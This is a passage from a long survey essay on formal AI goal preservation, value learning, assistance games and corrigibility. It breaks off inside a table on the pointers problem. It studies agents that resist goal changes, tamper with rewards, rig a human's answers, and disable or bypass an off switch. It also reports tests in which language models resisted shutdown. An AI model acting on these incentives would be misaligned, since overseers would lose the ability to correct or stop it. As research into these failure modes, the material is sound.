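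The theorem therefore allows the machine to change its goal only if the change serves the old goal. It does not protect the machine's intelligence in the same way. Schmidhuber mentions environments where a machine earns the most reward by repeating one pleasurable action forever, as fast as possible. In such an environment, a Gödel machine might delete most of its software, including the proof searcher.

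### Omohundro's argument

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their utility functions, whatever their design. He called this a drive, by which he meant a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it. His *AGI-08 Talk*, given in 2008, sets out the steps:

1. A powerful system with a goal will want to improve its own software, because an improvement helps it from then on.
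2. A mistake in rewriting itself could also do harm from then on, so the system will study itself and make its goals explicit.
3. A system with inconsistent preferences can waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles forever. To rule out such losses, the system will come to maximise expected utility.
4. Changing the utility function would change all its future behaviour. A book-loving agent that acquired the goal of burning books would work against everything it now wants, so it will guard against such a change.

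The third step is the most doubtful. *AI prediction case study 5* objects that the expected utility theorem shows how an inconsistent agent can lose, but not that an AI would be driven to become consistent. Bostrom similarly argues that inconsistent beliefs do little harm to an agent that never meets a clever bookmaker. *Math for AI safety* (2026) adds that exact maximisation would take unlimited computing power. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) holds that no utility function could capture a living thing's values, because those values evolved at different times and respond to different contexts.

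An agent may not need a utility function to have a reason to keep its goal. Consider a planner whose goal is to have block B on block C. It has no utility function, but if it could foresee that editing its goal would leave B off C, its current goal would give it a reason not to make the edit.

### A pill that changes the goal

Suppose a librarian's only final goal is the survival of books. She gives a utility of 1 to each book she saves and −1 to each book she burns. Someone offers her a pill that would reverse these numbers. She expects that she would save 100 books without the pill and burn 1,000 with it, because burning books is easier than saving them.

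After taking the pill, she would score the result at 1,000. But she has to decide now, using her present utility function. It scores taking the pill at −1,000 and refusing it at 100, so she refuses.

She keeps her goal only as a means to saving books, so she would give it up if doing so saved enough of them. If a donor promises to rescue 1,200 other books on condition that she takes the pill, she accepts, because taking it is worth 1,200 − 1,000 = 200. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, gives similar cases. A system that had become very poor might accept payment to start promoting a marketer's products, and a defeated military system might give up some of its goals to avoid destruction. He expects a chess robot under no such pressure to resist attempts to make it value checkers too, because it would then play less chess.

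### Exceptions

Bostrom uses the term "goal-content integrity" for an agent's tendency to protect its final goals. He thinks it is more fundamental than survival for software agents, which can switch bodies or make exact copies of themselves. He lists four kinds of situation in which an agent may deliberately change a final goal, and Omohundro had described versions of three of them.

- **Social signalling.** If others can inspect an agent's goals, it may gain by adopting one that they trust, such as keeping promises for their own sake. Omohundro's example, which he credits to Carl Shulman, is a final goal of retaliating even at a loss, which deters attackers who can see it.
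- **Other people's preferences.** Someone else may care what the agent wants, as the librarian's donor does.
- **Preferences about one's own goals.** An agent may have the final goal of becoming compassionate. Omohundro imagines a stranger case, where utility is the length of time for which the agent's stored utility function has the value zero. The agent does best by overwriting it.
- **Storage costs.** Suppose a clause about icy roads has a 1% chance of ever mattering, would then be worth 50 units, and takes up memory that the agent could use to gain 2. Keeping the clause is worth 0.5, so the agent deletes it.

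In each case, the agent judges the change by its current goals. The reasoning that usually leads it to keep its utility function therefore also leads to the exceptions, and how often they arise depends on the agent's circumstances. Omohundro considers them rare. That seems right for the self-referring utility function but less so for signalling, since any agent that bargains with others may benefit from being trustworthy.

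Having several goals complicates the argument further. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that what helps an agent achieve one of its goals may not help it achieve the whole set. The paper makes this point about self-preservation, but it also applies to preserving goals. If the librarian also wanted peace with a neighbour who hated her collection, she might do better overall by caring less about books.

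### Three ways to score a future self

Everitt, Filan and colleagues turned Omohundro's argument into a theorem in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016). In their model, each action affects the world and also selects the policy or utility function the agent will use next. They compare three agents, which would treat the librarian's pill as follows.

| Agent | Utility function that scores the future | Behaviour it predicts after the pill | Pill | No pill | Choice |
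|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | Burning books | 1,000 | 100 | Takes it |
| Ignorant | The one it has now | Saving books | 100 | 100 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | The one it has now | Burning books | −1,000 | 100 | Refuses |

A hedonistic agent that could choose any pill would do even better with one that made it give every outcome the highest score. Everitt and colleagues imagine a chess program that is rewarded for winning and finds a bug in its text interface that lets it enter a command setting its utility to 1 whatever happens. A hedonistic program would use the command and might then pursue only its own survival, to keep receiving that utility.

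The ignorant agent's design assumes that its actions cannot affect the agent itself. It has no incentive to change itself, but it may damage its own circuits because it does not distinguish between damaging them and leaving them alone.

The realistic agent would not use the chess command, because it foresees that it would stop trying to win. Everitt and colleagues prove that if such an agent starts with an optimal policy, any policy it later adopts will also be optimal by the original utility function in every situation that actually arises. The agent assigns every observation a nonzero probability, so adopting a policy that leads to a bad choice after any observation would lower its expected utility, and an optimal agent would not adopt it.

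The theorem does not rule out reward tampering, so a realistic chess program whose goal is reward could still alter the chessboard software to report wins that never happened.

Everitt and colleagues call the realistic agent's good performance "nearly tautological", since the agent maximises the same quantity they use to measure performance. Comparing it with the hedonistic agent is more informative, because both maximise expected utility without error but only the realistic agent keeps its goal. Skill at maximising therefore does not by itself make an agent protect its goal.

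Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) reach a related conclusion in philosophy in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. Instrumental rationality requires agents to take the necessary means to the goals they have. An agent that drops a goal no longer has it, so dropping it doesn't violate this requirement. On LessWrong, an online forum, one reader replied that the agents worth fearing hold their goals as Gandhi held his aim of avoiding murder, and would protect them. Another reply describes agents that score all future states by their current values, as the realistic agent does. The replies are convincing about such agents, but they don't show that an agent must be like this to be rational, which Southan, Ward and Semler deny.

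### What the theorem leaves out

Everitt and colleagues assume that an agent's self-modifications do not directly affect its utility or what it observes. This assumption excludes Bostrom's exceptions. In the donor's offer, for example, what happens in the world depends on whether the librarian takes the pill. An agent that wants to become compassionate is also excluded, because its utility function refers to its own goals.

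They also assume that the agent never makes a mistake in choosing. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, drop that assumption. Their agent may choose an action whose expected utility falls short of the best by up to ε. After t steps of possible self-modification, the most it can lose from then on is roughly

min(ε / γ^(t−1), 1 / (1 − γ))

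where γ is the discount factor and the second term is the most that any agent could earn. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the possible loss grows from 0.01 at the first step to about 0.1 at step 23, and reaches the maximum of 10 by step 67. Discounting causes the growth. A self-modification that will do great harm in the distant future looks like a tiny error today, so an agent that tolerates tiny errors may accept it.

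An agent that chooses perfectly but has slightly wrong beliefs does not deteriorate in this way. With the same numbers, the formula gives a loss of about 1.65 for a belief error of 0.01, whether or not the agent can modify itself, and the loss does not grow with time. These worst-case figures from Tětek and colleagues do not mean that every imperfect agent would do so badly, but they show that being nearly rational does not guarantee a nearly stable goal.

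A stable goal is also a problem if the designer wrote down the wrong one, because a realistic agent will resist correction. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proves that any goal that places no value on its own continuation can be converted into one that leads the agent to accept updates but otherwise behave the same way. The proof assumes that accepting an update affects only whether the goal survives. Whether an agent preserves its goal therefore depends partly on what the goal is.

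These results describe agents with a known utility function. Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, reviews tests in which language models resisted shutdown or replacement, mostly in scenarios that researchers designed to provoke resistance. *Math for AI safety* notes that no theory can yet predict from an agent's training which utility function it will act on, so it is hard to say what a model that resists shutdown or replacement would be protecting.

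### Possible pairings and lasting ones

Even if any goal can be combined with any knowledge of the world, an agent might not keep its goal after learning more or redesigning itself. Goal preservation is the further claim that a realistic agent will keep its goal, so one that wants wet parcels will go on wanting them however much it improves. In slides for a 2014 talk, *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good*, Omohundro lists goal preservation among the drives and then states that a system's intelligence and goals are orthogonal. Neither claim implies the other, because every combination could be possible even if most agents' goals drifted, and all agents could keep their goals even if only a few combinations were possible.

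Keeping its goal can even cause an agent to lose its intelligence. Bostrom concedes that an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The Gödel machine that deletes its proof searcher is a similar case.

A less extreme agent may give up some of its ability to learn. Designers sometimes make an agent try actions at random so it does not get stuck with a wrong world model. Everitt and colleagues warn that a realistic agent may remove this feature, because random actions usually lower its expected utility. In *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026), Wang and colleagues found a more general conflict, in which changes that improve an agent's performance can also undermine the conditions it needs to learn from later evidence. Independent formation fails in these cases because the agent's goal influences how it will form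 its beliefs as well as what it looks at.

### When learning removes the concepts in a goal

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers agents that, unlike those discussed so far, cannot state their old goal in terms of their new knowledge. In the paper, "ontology" means the model that an agent uses to predict and evaluate the results of its actions. If the agent's utility function refers to things in that model, and the agent adopts a better model without them, it faces an ontological crisis and must reinterpret its goal before it can plan.

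In one of de Blanc's examples, an agent that knows classical physics aims to keep part of a room at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. It then learns quantum physics. Atoms are not fundamental in its new model and may not appear in it, so the agent can no longer use the old definition to determine which states are good.

De Blanc proposes translating the states of the new model into states of the old one and then applying the old utility function. A translation may be uncertain, so it gives each new state a set of probabilities over the old ones. To find a good translation, de Blanc looks for a pair, one in each direction, that makes the two models match as closely as possible in how actions change the state and in what the agent will see.

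He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that there are five places. After ten runs from random starting points, the best translation was roughly this:

| Place in the new model | Place in the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
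| 3 | 2 or 3, with a probability of about 1/2 each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

The agent's goal becomes standing at place 5, as most people would expect. The result is less obvious if the agent originally wanted to stand at place 3. The same translation then gives a utility of 1 to place 4 and about 0.5 to place 3, the middle of the corridor. The agent had no such preference for the middle before, and it has learned only the corridor's length.

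De Blanc calls his method ad hoc, and it takes too much computing to use on large models. It also requires choosing what the translation should preserve. He admits that a less natural interpretation is possible, in which the agent is one step from the right-hand end because the corridor is longer than it thought. Knowing the corridor's true length does not settle which interpretation is right.

AIXI avoids ontological crises because its goal refers only to reward, which is one of its percepts, and its set of possible percepts stays the same whatever it learns. Everitt and colleagues' agents avoid them too, since their utility functions refer only to actions and percepts. But people who worry about goal preservation often have a different kind of agent in mind. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) explicitly mean a machine whose utility function assigns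 value to states of affairs, not one that only maximises reward. That machine could face an ontological crisis even if it didn't want to change its goal.

In *The Orthogonality Thesis*, Gillis uses such crises to argue that intelligence and goals do not vary freely. Some utility functions do not correspond to anything in the physics of our universe, and he holds that minds with those functions would not work. This is a good objection to combining every goal with every world model. But goals that an agent can state in terms of its best model can still be combined freely with world models, and those goals could still include wanting dry parcels or wet ones.

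Bostrom mentions ontological change only in a footnote, as a reason for an agent to change how it represents its goal. This fits the corridor example, where one translation seems clearly better than the others. But in the temperature example, two agents could start with the same goal, learn the same physics and translate the goal differently without either having a false belief.

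## Agents that learn which utility function to maximise, from 2011

An agent that protects its utility function also protects any mistakes its designer made in specifying it. In *Learning What to Value*, Dewey (2011) proposed a "value learner", an agent that starts out unsure which utility function is right and treats experience as evidence about it. Unlike the agents in most earlier models, a value learner has beliefs about what is good, so the facts it discovers can change what it pursues.

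### Dewey's three rules

Dewey started from AIXI and compared three designs. Each considers every complete history h that might follow an action a, and picks the action with the highest sum of P(h | a) × value(h). They differ only in how they value a history:

- A reward maximiser adds up the rewards in h.
- An observation-utility maximiser applies one fixed utility function, U(h).
- A value learner has a pool of utility functions and averages the scores they give to h, weighting each by the probability that it is the right one: Σ P(U | h) × U(h).

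Dewey rejected the first design because, like AIXI, it pursues the reward itself and not what people want the reward to stand for. An observation-utility maximiser receives no reward from outside. Dewey argued that it would not tamper with its sensors either, because its utility function takes the whole history as input, including the agent's own actions. If a robot wraps its moisture sensor in plastic, the wrapping is part of the history, and a well-designed U assigns no value to the dry readings that follow. The argument depends heavily on U being well designed. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent also has a fixed utility function, but that function counts observations regardless of how the agent obtained them, so the agent uses the delusion box. Dewey's argument therefore covers only tampering that leaves a trace in the robot's history and that the designer designed U to detect.

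Value learning was meant to ease the difficulty of writing a utility function by hand. The designer no longer has to say which utility function is right, but she still has to supply the pool of candidate functions and the rule P(U | h), which determines what counts as evidence for each one. Neither is easy to write if the agent is supposed to learn human values. Sotala's *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* points out that nobody has a satisfactory definition of those values.

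### Asking, or rigging the answer

Suppose a delivery robot does not know whether its owner cares about dryness or speed, and considers the two equally likely. The covered route is worth 10 if she cares about dryness, the short route is worth 10 if she cares about speed, and the wrong route is worth nothing. The robot can act at once, or it can ask her first, which subtracts 1 from the total. Her answers are 90% reliable. It can also ask a leading question ("You'd like it quickly, wouldn't you?"), to which she always says yes. That subtracts only 0.5, because the conversation is shorter.

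| Choice | Calculation | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.5 × 10 | 5 |
| Ask properly | 0.9 × 10 − 1 | 8 |
| Rig the answer, if the rule takes answers at face value | 0.9 × 10 − 0.5 | 8.5 |
| Rig the answer, if the rule treats rigged answers as no evidence | 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 | 4.5 |

With the face-value rule, the robot rigs the answer. With the other rule, it asks properly.

The forum essay *Value learners & wireheading* reports Dewey's claim that an agent with well-behaved probabilities cannot deliberately make one of its utility functions more probable. The proper question fits this claim because it is equally likely to move the probability of speed to 0.9 or to 0.1, so the average stays at 0.5. But under the face-value rule, the leading question is certain to move it to 0.9.

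The face-value rule does not obviously break the laws of probability, since the probabilities it gives the two functions add up to 1 after every history. The rule would even be coherent for a robot that thought its question made speed the right goal. To exclude the rule, we have to also assume that the right goal was settled before the robot asked its question, and that its choice of question reveals nothing about that goal. Dewey's claim is true of agents whose designers built in those assumptions, but his decision formula doesn't contain them, because it leaves P(U | h) to the designer.

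### Cake or death

Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015) examines how an agent's present values can interfere with learning new ones. In his example, an agent considers it equally likely that it should value cakes or deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask which it should value.

If the agent scores its future actions by its present, evenly split values, it will not ask whether cake or death is right. A cake is worth 0.5 to it now and three deaths are worth 1.5. Asking leads to each outcome half the time, for an average of 1, so causing three deaths without asking scores higher. The agent should instead score each outcome by the values it will have learned by then. A cake is then worth 1 if cake is right, and three deaths are worth 3 if death is right, so asking is worth 2 on average. Armstrong says that some papers, including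 Dewey's, mix the two ways of scoring.

The remedy isn't enough if the agent can guess the answer. Suppose it has worked out that it would be told "cake". If it asks, it will make one cake, worth 1. If it doesn't ask, its rule still weights the two values equally and three deaths are worth 1.5, so it prefers not to ask. If cakes had been the easier option, it would have made an effort to get the answer confirmed.

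Armstrong therefore required that no action change the expected probability that a given utility function is correct, because an agent that knows what it will come to value should value it already. He called this "conservation of expected ethics". He then found a case that meets this requirement and still goes wrong. An agent unsure whether cake or death is right can produce either three of one or one of the other, and will learn which is easier before it acts. A reliable source would tell it that the harder one is right. Hearing this would lower the agent's expected utility from 1.5 to 1, so it avoids the source. The requirement is still met because cake and death are treated symmetrically, which keeps the expected probability of each at one half. Armstrong's final condition requires the expected probability to stay the same given any fact, such as "cakes are easy". He did not know how to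 build an agent that satisfies it, and thought it might be too strong to be useful.

His alternative drops probabilities over utility functions and instead compensates the agent for changing its goal. Suppose a robot expects to score 100 if it keeps pursuing dryness and 60 if it switches to speed. When the signal to switch arrives, it receives a constant 40 on top of its speed score, so it has no reason to seek or avoid the signal. But such an agent would sacrifice anything it might value later for a tiny gain now, and it has no motive to maintain the machinery that updates its goals.

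### When is learning a goal really learning?

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues developed a general theory of these cases in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020). They call a learning process riggable if the agent's policy can change the reward function it expects to learn. A process is uninfluenceable if the right reward function depends only on the environment, so the agent can discover it but not affect it.

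Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an agent can still exploit some unriggable ones. For example, suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white and wants white to win, or plays black and wants black to win. Before the toss, the program can reverse which side it will want to win, but not which side it will play. Each goal has a probability of one half whether or not it does this, so the process is unriggable. The program does best to reverse its goal, because it will then want its own side to lose, and losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

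Armstrong and colleagues also simulated an agent on a small grid that must choose between a banker's money, worth 10, and a doctor's stethoscope, worth 1. Each move lowers its score by 0.1. The standard agent adopts whichever career the first parent it visits recommends, and stays evenly split between the two careers if it visits neither parent. A "counterfactual" agent instead pursues the career its mother would recommend if it went straight to her. In the table, the correct career is the one the mother recommends.

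| What the agent knows about the answers | What the standard agent does | Its true reward | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say banker, father doctor | Visits the mother first, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say doctor | Avoids both parents and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each is equally likely to say either, independently | Asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
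| They will agree, but either answer is equally likely | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the top row, the standard agent makes a trip to hear an answer it already knows, because its rule counts only answers it has received. In the second row, it stays away for the same reason. The standard agent's process is uninfluenceable only in the last row, where the two agents behave identically.

The counterfactual method can make any learning process uninfluenceable. An agent told to maximise whatever someone will write in an envelope in an hour can write the note itself. If the instruction instead refers to what would have been written had nobody switched the agent on, forging a note doesn't help the agent. But the designer must define the rule's terms in advance, such as what counts as a parent and as asking if the rule is to ask a parent. Armstrong and colleagues expect that any process people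 can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so an owner who wants to be able to correct the rule later has to give up some of this protection.

### Assistance games

In Dewey's model, the owner is only a source of evidence. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) made her a second player. In this model, now usually called an assistance game, a human and a robot receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ that only the human knows. The robot starts with a probability distribution over θ and learns from what the human does. It isn't supposed to copy her desires, so a robot that watches its owner every morning should learn that she wants coffee without starting to want coffee itself.

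Sharing a reward gives the human a reason to teach the robot. In one of their examples, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. The human makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If a paperclip is worth 0.49 to her and a staple 0.51, she would make two staples if she were working alone. A robot that initially considered every θ equally likely, and assumed she was working alone, would conclude that she prefers staples, perhaps strongly, and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, the robot infers that she is nearly indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Her own items are then worth 0.02 less, but the robot's are worth 4.1 more.

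A person's actions sometimes fail to teach a robot her goal. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a person and a robot building one of two shapes from blocks. At one point, the shape she wants requires the next block to go at the side, while the other shape allows the side or the top. If the robot gives her shape a probability of b and assumes she acts as if alone, seeing her choose the side raises that probability to 2b/(1 + b). A starting probability of 0.25 rises only to 0.4, so the robot finishes the wrong shape. Whenever the starting probability is below one third, nothing she does with that block can prevent this. If the robot instead expects her to teach, it infers that she would have chosen the top for the other shape, and identifies her goal in one step. The proof covers a restricted class of games, but it shows how much depends on the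 way the robot interprets evidence, even when the true goal is among those it considers.

### The off switch

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), the same researchers asked whether a robot that is unsure of its goal would let someone turn it off. The robot can carry out a plan immediately, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait while the human decides whether to press the switch.

Suppose a robot thinks its plan is worth 10 to its user with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting immediately has an expected value of 2, and switching itself off has a value of 0. If the user always judges correctly, waiting for her decision has an expected value of 6, because she will stop the plan exactly when it is bad. The robot therefore has a reason to keep its off switch working, since her decision gives it information about the plan's value. If it were already certain that the plan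 was good, it would gain nothing by waiting.

If she sometimes errs, more learning can reverse the robot's choice. If she makes the wrong decision 10% of the time, waiting is worth 5, which is still better than acting. But if the robot becomes 95% sure that the plan is good, acting is worth 9 and waiting only 8.5, so it bypasses her. With these payoffs, a robot that favours the plan waits only as long as she is less likely to be wrong than it is. Bypassing the human may sometimes be what we want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off.

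Whether an agent accepts shutdown can also depend on what it and the human each know. *Human Control* (2023) proves that an assistance-game agent will shut down when it should if four conditions hold, one of which is that it knows everything the human has observed. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), Garber and colleagues showed in 2025 that private information can lead even an agent with the right goal to resist shutdown. For example, a robot might ignore its owner's order to shut down if only the robot has seen the forecast.

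### When the robot has nothing left to learn

The best-known objection to this approach is "fully updated deference", which comes from Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI. A robot that defers because it is uncertain will stop deferring once it has learned all it can. It may not defer before then either. Suppose the owner of the robot in the earlier example could turn it off and carry the parcel herself, which would be worth 7 whichever route she prefers. If the robot had to act at once, for an expected 5, it would let her turn it off. But asking first and then acting is worth 8, so the robot does better to stay on, find out what she wants and deliver the parcel itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had acknowledged that a robot with other sources of information may disable the switch, learn, and then decide.

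*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) records a disagreement over whether this behaviour is a feature or a bug. The answer depends on the pool and the rule. If both are right, the robot that stays on serves its owner better, by 8 to 7, but an off switch is there for cases in which the designer got something wrong. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a hypothetical AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. It is uncertain about the colour, so it can learn from people, but once it has learned that the answer is red, it has no further use for them.

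*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives a less fanciful example. An action is worth 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1, and a safe alternative is worth 1. One robot in ten has a sign error in its reward formula, so it thinks the action is worth 54 when θ is 1. This robot takes the action whatever its owner advises and however much it learns about θ, because the mistake is in its reward formula, not in its beliefs about θ. Adding a shutdown instruction doesn't help if the robot is free to decide whether to follow it. Hard-coding obedience helps until the robot finds a way to avoid situations in which its owner can give the instruction.

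Stuart Russell, one of the inventors of the assistance game, debated the objection with Yudkowsky in an exchange that the 2022 essay reproduces. Russell compared learning human preferences to calculating the square root of an enormous number, where writing down a correct algorithm is real progress over guessing the answer. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning preferences is probably much simpler than the preferences themselves, but replied that if the rule leads to the wrong utility function, the robot will resist shutdown just as it would if someone had typed that function in. Both points seem right, because Russell was addressing how hard the goal is to specify and Yudkowsky what happens if the specification fails.

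Recent work has partly moved away from relying on uncertainty. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that a small set of utility functions is enough to make an agent accept correction in a version of the off-switch game, without requiring it to be unsure what people prefer. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) keeps the uncertainty and extends it to the human's rationality, though both players must still know the probabilities involved. *The Veto Variable* (2026) conjectures that real systems will mostly have settled goals, so the argument that uncertainty makes agents defer will seldom apply. It acknowledges the researcher Paul Christiano's rival view that rewarding deference in training could make it stable.

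### The rule stays an input

A value learner's goal looks as if it changes, but there is a sense in which it never does. Its value for a history is

U*(h) = Σ P(U | h) × U(h)

and, as *Value learners & wireheading* points out, this is simply another fixed function of the history. The robot that came to favour speed after talking to its owner had the same U* before and after. If she later tried to replace its rule for interpreting answers, it would judge the replacement by U*, and might resist for the reasons Omohundro gave.

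Still, Dewey's design changes the relationship between knowledge and goals. Two AIXI robots whose owners want different things learn different ways to earn reward, whereas two value learners come to give most of the weight to different utility functions. Independent formation fails by design, because what the robot pursues is meant to depend on what it learns. Given a pool of utility functions and a rule for weighting them, the relevant facts determine whether a robot that knows them all favours dryness or speed.

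But the facts have this effect only through the rule. Imagine a second robot with the same pool and world model, but with a rule that counts the owner's answers in reverse. When she says she wants speed, it becomes 90% confident that dryness is right and takes the covered route. It heard her correctly, and it can predict as well as the first robot which route would please her. *Am I understanding the problem of fully updated deference correctly?* calls learning the human utility function the easy step, since even an agent with the wrong goal would do it for instrumental reasons. *Corrigibility Transformation* notes that the off-switch result assumes the agent is already trying to serve a human's utility function. In his model, Armstrong defines a moral fact as any fact that the agent "has been programmed to consider relevant to its morality". Under that definition, someone has to decide which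 facts count as moral before the agent can learn any of them.

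## Formal goals that point at human values, from 2012

The designer of a value learner has to supply a set of possible utility functions and a rule for weighting them. A shorter way to specify both is with a pointer-based goal, which refers to something else, such as human values, that determines its content. "Obey the law" is an everyday example. Someone can adopt that goal without knowing what the law requires, and if the law changes, they will act differently while keeping the same goal.

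Bostrom calls this approach indirect normativity. EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* gives the example of defining an AI's values as whatever a rational agent would value under ideal conditions. Yudkowsky proposed an informal version in 2004, and Paul Christiano wrote a precise one in 2012.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, imagines a man, Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, when it is in box B. Someone who knows this and hands him box A has done what he asked without helping him. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is for box A but his volition is for box B, since he would choose box B if he knew where the diamond was. In the two-input model, a helper keeps Fred's utility function and replaces his probabilities with better ones.

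Another of Yudkowsky's cases is harder to fit into that model. Fred has decided to kill Steve, supposedly to protect other people but really out of hatred. He also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he would be horrified by his decision if he hated Steve less. Yudkowsky does not count the killing as part of Fred's volition. The helper has to correct Fred's desires as well as his beliefs, and so must decide which desires should overrule the others.

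Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligent AI should start by carrying out humanity's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). Roughly, this is what people would agree on wanting if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be, and had developed together for longer. He warned that describing a program as extrapolating volition does not make it do so. A programmer could give the same description to a program that simulates replacing a person with a potted plant and interprets the waving of its leaves.

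In CEV, a strong, clear preference among 10% of people might outweigh a weak, confused one among 60%. The AI should also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive could understand. Yudkowsky thinks this is probably a good reason to stop people destroying cheesecakes, but maybe not to fill their lives with them. An ordinary expected-utility agent would not make that distinction, because if a cheesecake is worth v with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise, making one gains 0.8v in expectation and destroying one loses 0.8v. CEV is therefore more than a utility function with unknown values.

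It may also fail to give a single answer. Yudkowsky acknowledges that if a hunter-gatherer spent years learning enough to design an AI, the design might depend on how those years went, and the original hunter-gatherer might not recognise any of his possible later selves. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* similarly contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who cares about a puzzle in a mathematical game. Yudkowsky answers that the AI should leave options open where people's future wishes are unpredictable, and shut down safely if those wishes are too chaotic to work out.

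### The sealed envelope

Bostrom gave a simpler example in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Someone writes down a set of values, seals the paper in an envelope, and gives an AI the final goal of realising whatever values the paper describes. Productivity Readers' *Superintelligence* (2020), a summary of the chapter, explains that the AI can't see the paper at first but can form hypotheses about it from other things people have written and from how they behave. If it learns that the writer spent her life planting trees, it may conclude that the values on the paper probably include forests, and start planting trees without opening the envelope.

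Everything the AI learns about people can improve its guesses about what they value. LessWrong's *Value Learning* calls this method unusual among ways of aligning AI because it improves as the AI becomes more capable. Bostrom therefore expects a superintelligence to understand easily what people intend, but the difficulty is making it care about their intentions.

The AI plants trees only because its goal names that envelope. Suppose a second AI's goal names another envelope, whose writer wanted the land cleared for houses. Both AIs could work out what is written in both envelopes, but the first would still plant trees and the second would cut them down.

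### Christiano's definition of a person

With an envelope, someone still has to write down the right values. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, replaced the written values with a mathematical definition of someone working out what those values are. To his knowledge, this was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results if an AI pursued it without restrictions, but he did not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

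*Superintelligence 21*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, outlines the definition, which has four parts:

1. Researchers collect very detailed data about a real person.
2. H is the simplest mathematical system that matches the data.
3. E is a virtual environment that gives H enormous computing power and lets H make copies of itself.
4. U is the utility function that H eventually reports as its own.

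The AI's goal is to maximise U. Whether U assigns a higher value to forests or to houses is now a mathematical question, like whether some enormous number is prime. It has one answer, which doesn't depend on what the AI wants or what anyone believes.

Without running the simulation, the AI can still reason about what H would probably report, partly by watching living people or asking them what they think they would conclude. If it assigns a probability of 0.7 to U favouring forests, it can act on that estimate while looking for better evidence. However, these are probabilities of mathematical statements, and standard decision theory does not explain how to assign them, because it assumes that an agent already knows everything that follows logically from what it knows. Some readers also worried that the AI might take over vast resources to calculate the answer more exactly.

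The definition assumes that H is the right person. The simplest system that matches the data might include quirks of the recording equipment, and which system is simplest depends on the programming language, as it does for AIXI. Christiano argued that errors would be easy to detect, because a slightly garbled simulation of a brain would make bad predictions about the person. This argument is more reassuring for situations like the ones in the data than for E, where H can consult a thousand copies of itself, because nobody has recorded a person doing that.

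The definition also assumes that deliberating in E does not distort the person's values. Yudkowsky had wanted to avoid extrapolating the person someone would become by making every decision alone in a padded cell. Christiano's H has company, but only from copies of itself and whatever else it creates, and they might pressure one another or adopt strange ideas. Christiano lets the deliberation continue until its conclusions settle, but a group can settle on a mistake. Anyone who can describe in advance how the deliberation might go wrong is judging it by a standard other than U, which suggests that U is not quite what we mean by the person's values.

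In a later version, Christiano relied on people living in the real world under an AI's protection, instead of a hypothetical person in a virtual one. He thought the AI could predict these people more easily, and that they would be less likely to reach conclusions real people would reject. He acknowledged a new risk that people asked to judge a possible future might favour it simply because they lived in it.

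The same method can define other parts of an agent. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* defines the utility of a world as how good the author would judge it to be after an idealised process of reflection. It then argues that people could also let the AI work out what choosing the best action means.

### The pointers problem

Suppose that H reports that it wants people to have fresh flowers. The AI still has to work out what counts as fresh. John Wentworth described the general difficulty in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). He models a person as an ordinary expected-utility maximiser whose utility depends on latent variables, which are things the person infers but does not observe directly, such as whether a stranger is happy. These variables belong to the person's own world model. An AI with a different world model needs to know what, if anything, they correspond to in its model.

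Suppose a florist wants her delivery robot to bring customers fresh flowers. In her world model, "fresh" is a single variable, which she infers from how flowers look. The robot's model has no such variable, but it tracks when each stem was cut and how much water it holds. In every bunch she has sold, the newly cut stems were also the ones full of water. The robot now has to choose one of three unusual bunches.

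| Bunch | Florist's probability of "fresh", from its looks | Newly cut? | Full of water? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old, dry and dyed | 0.95 | No | No |
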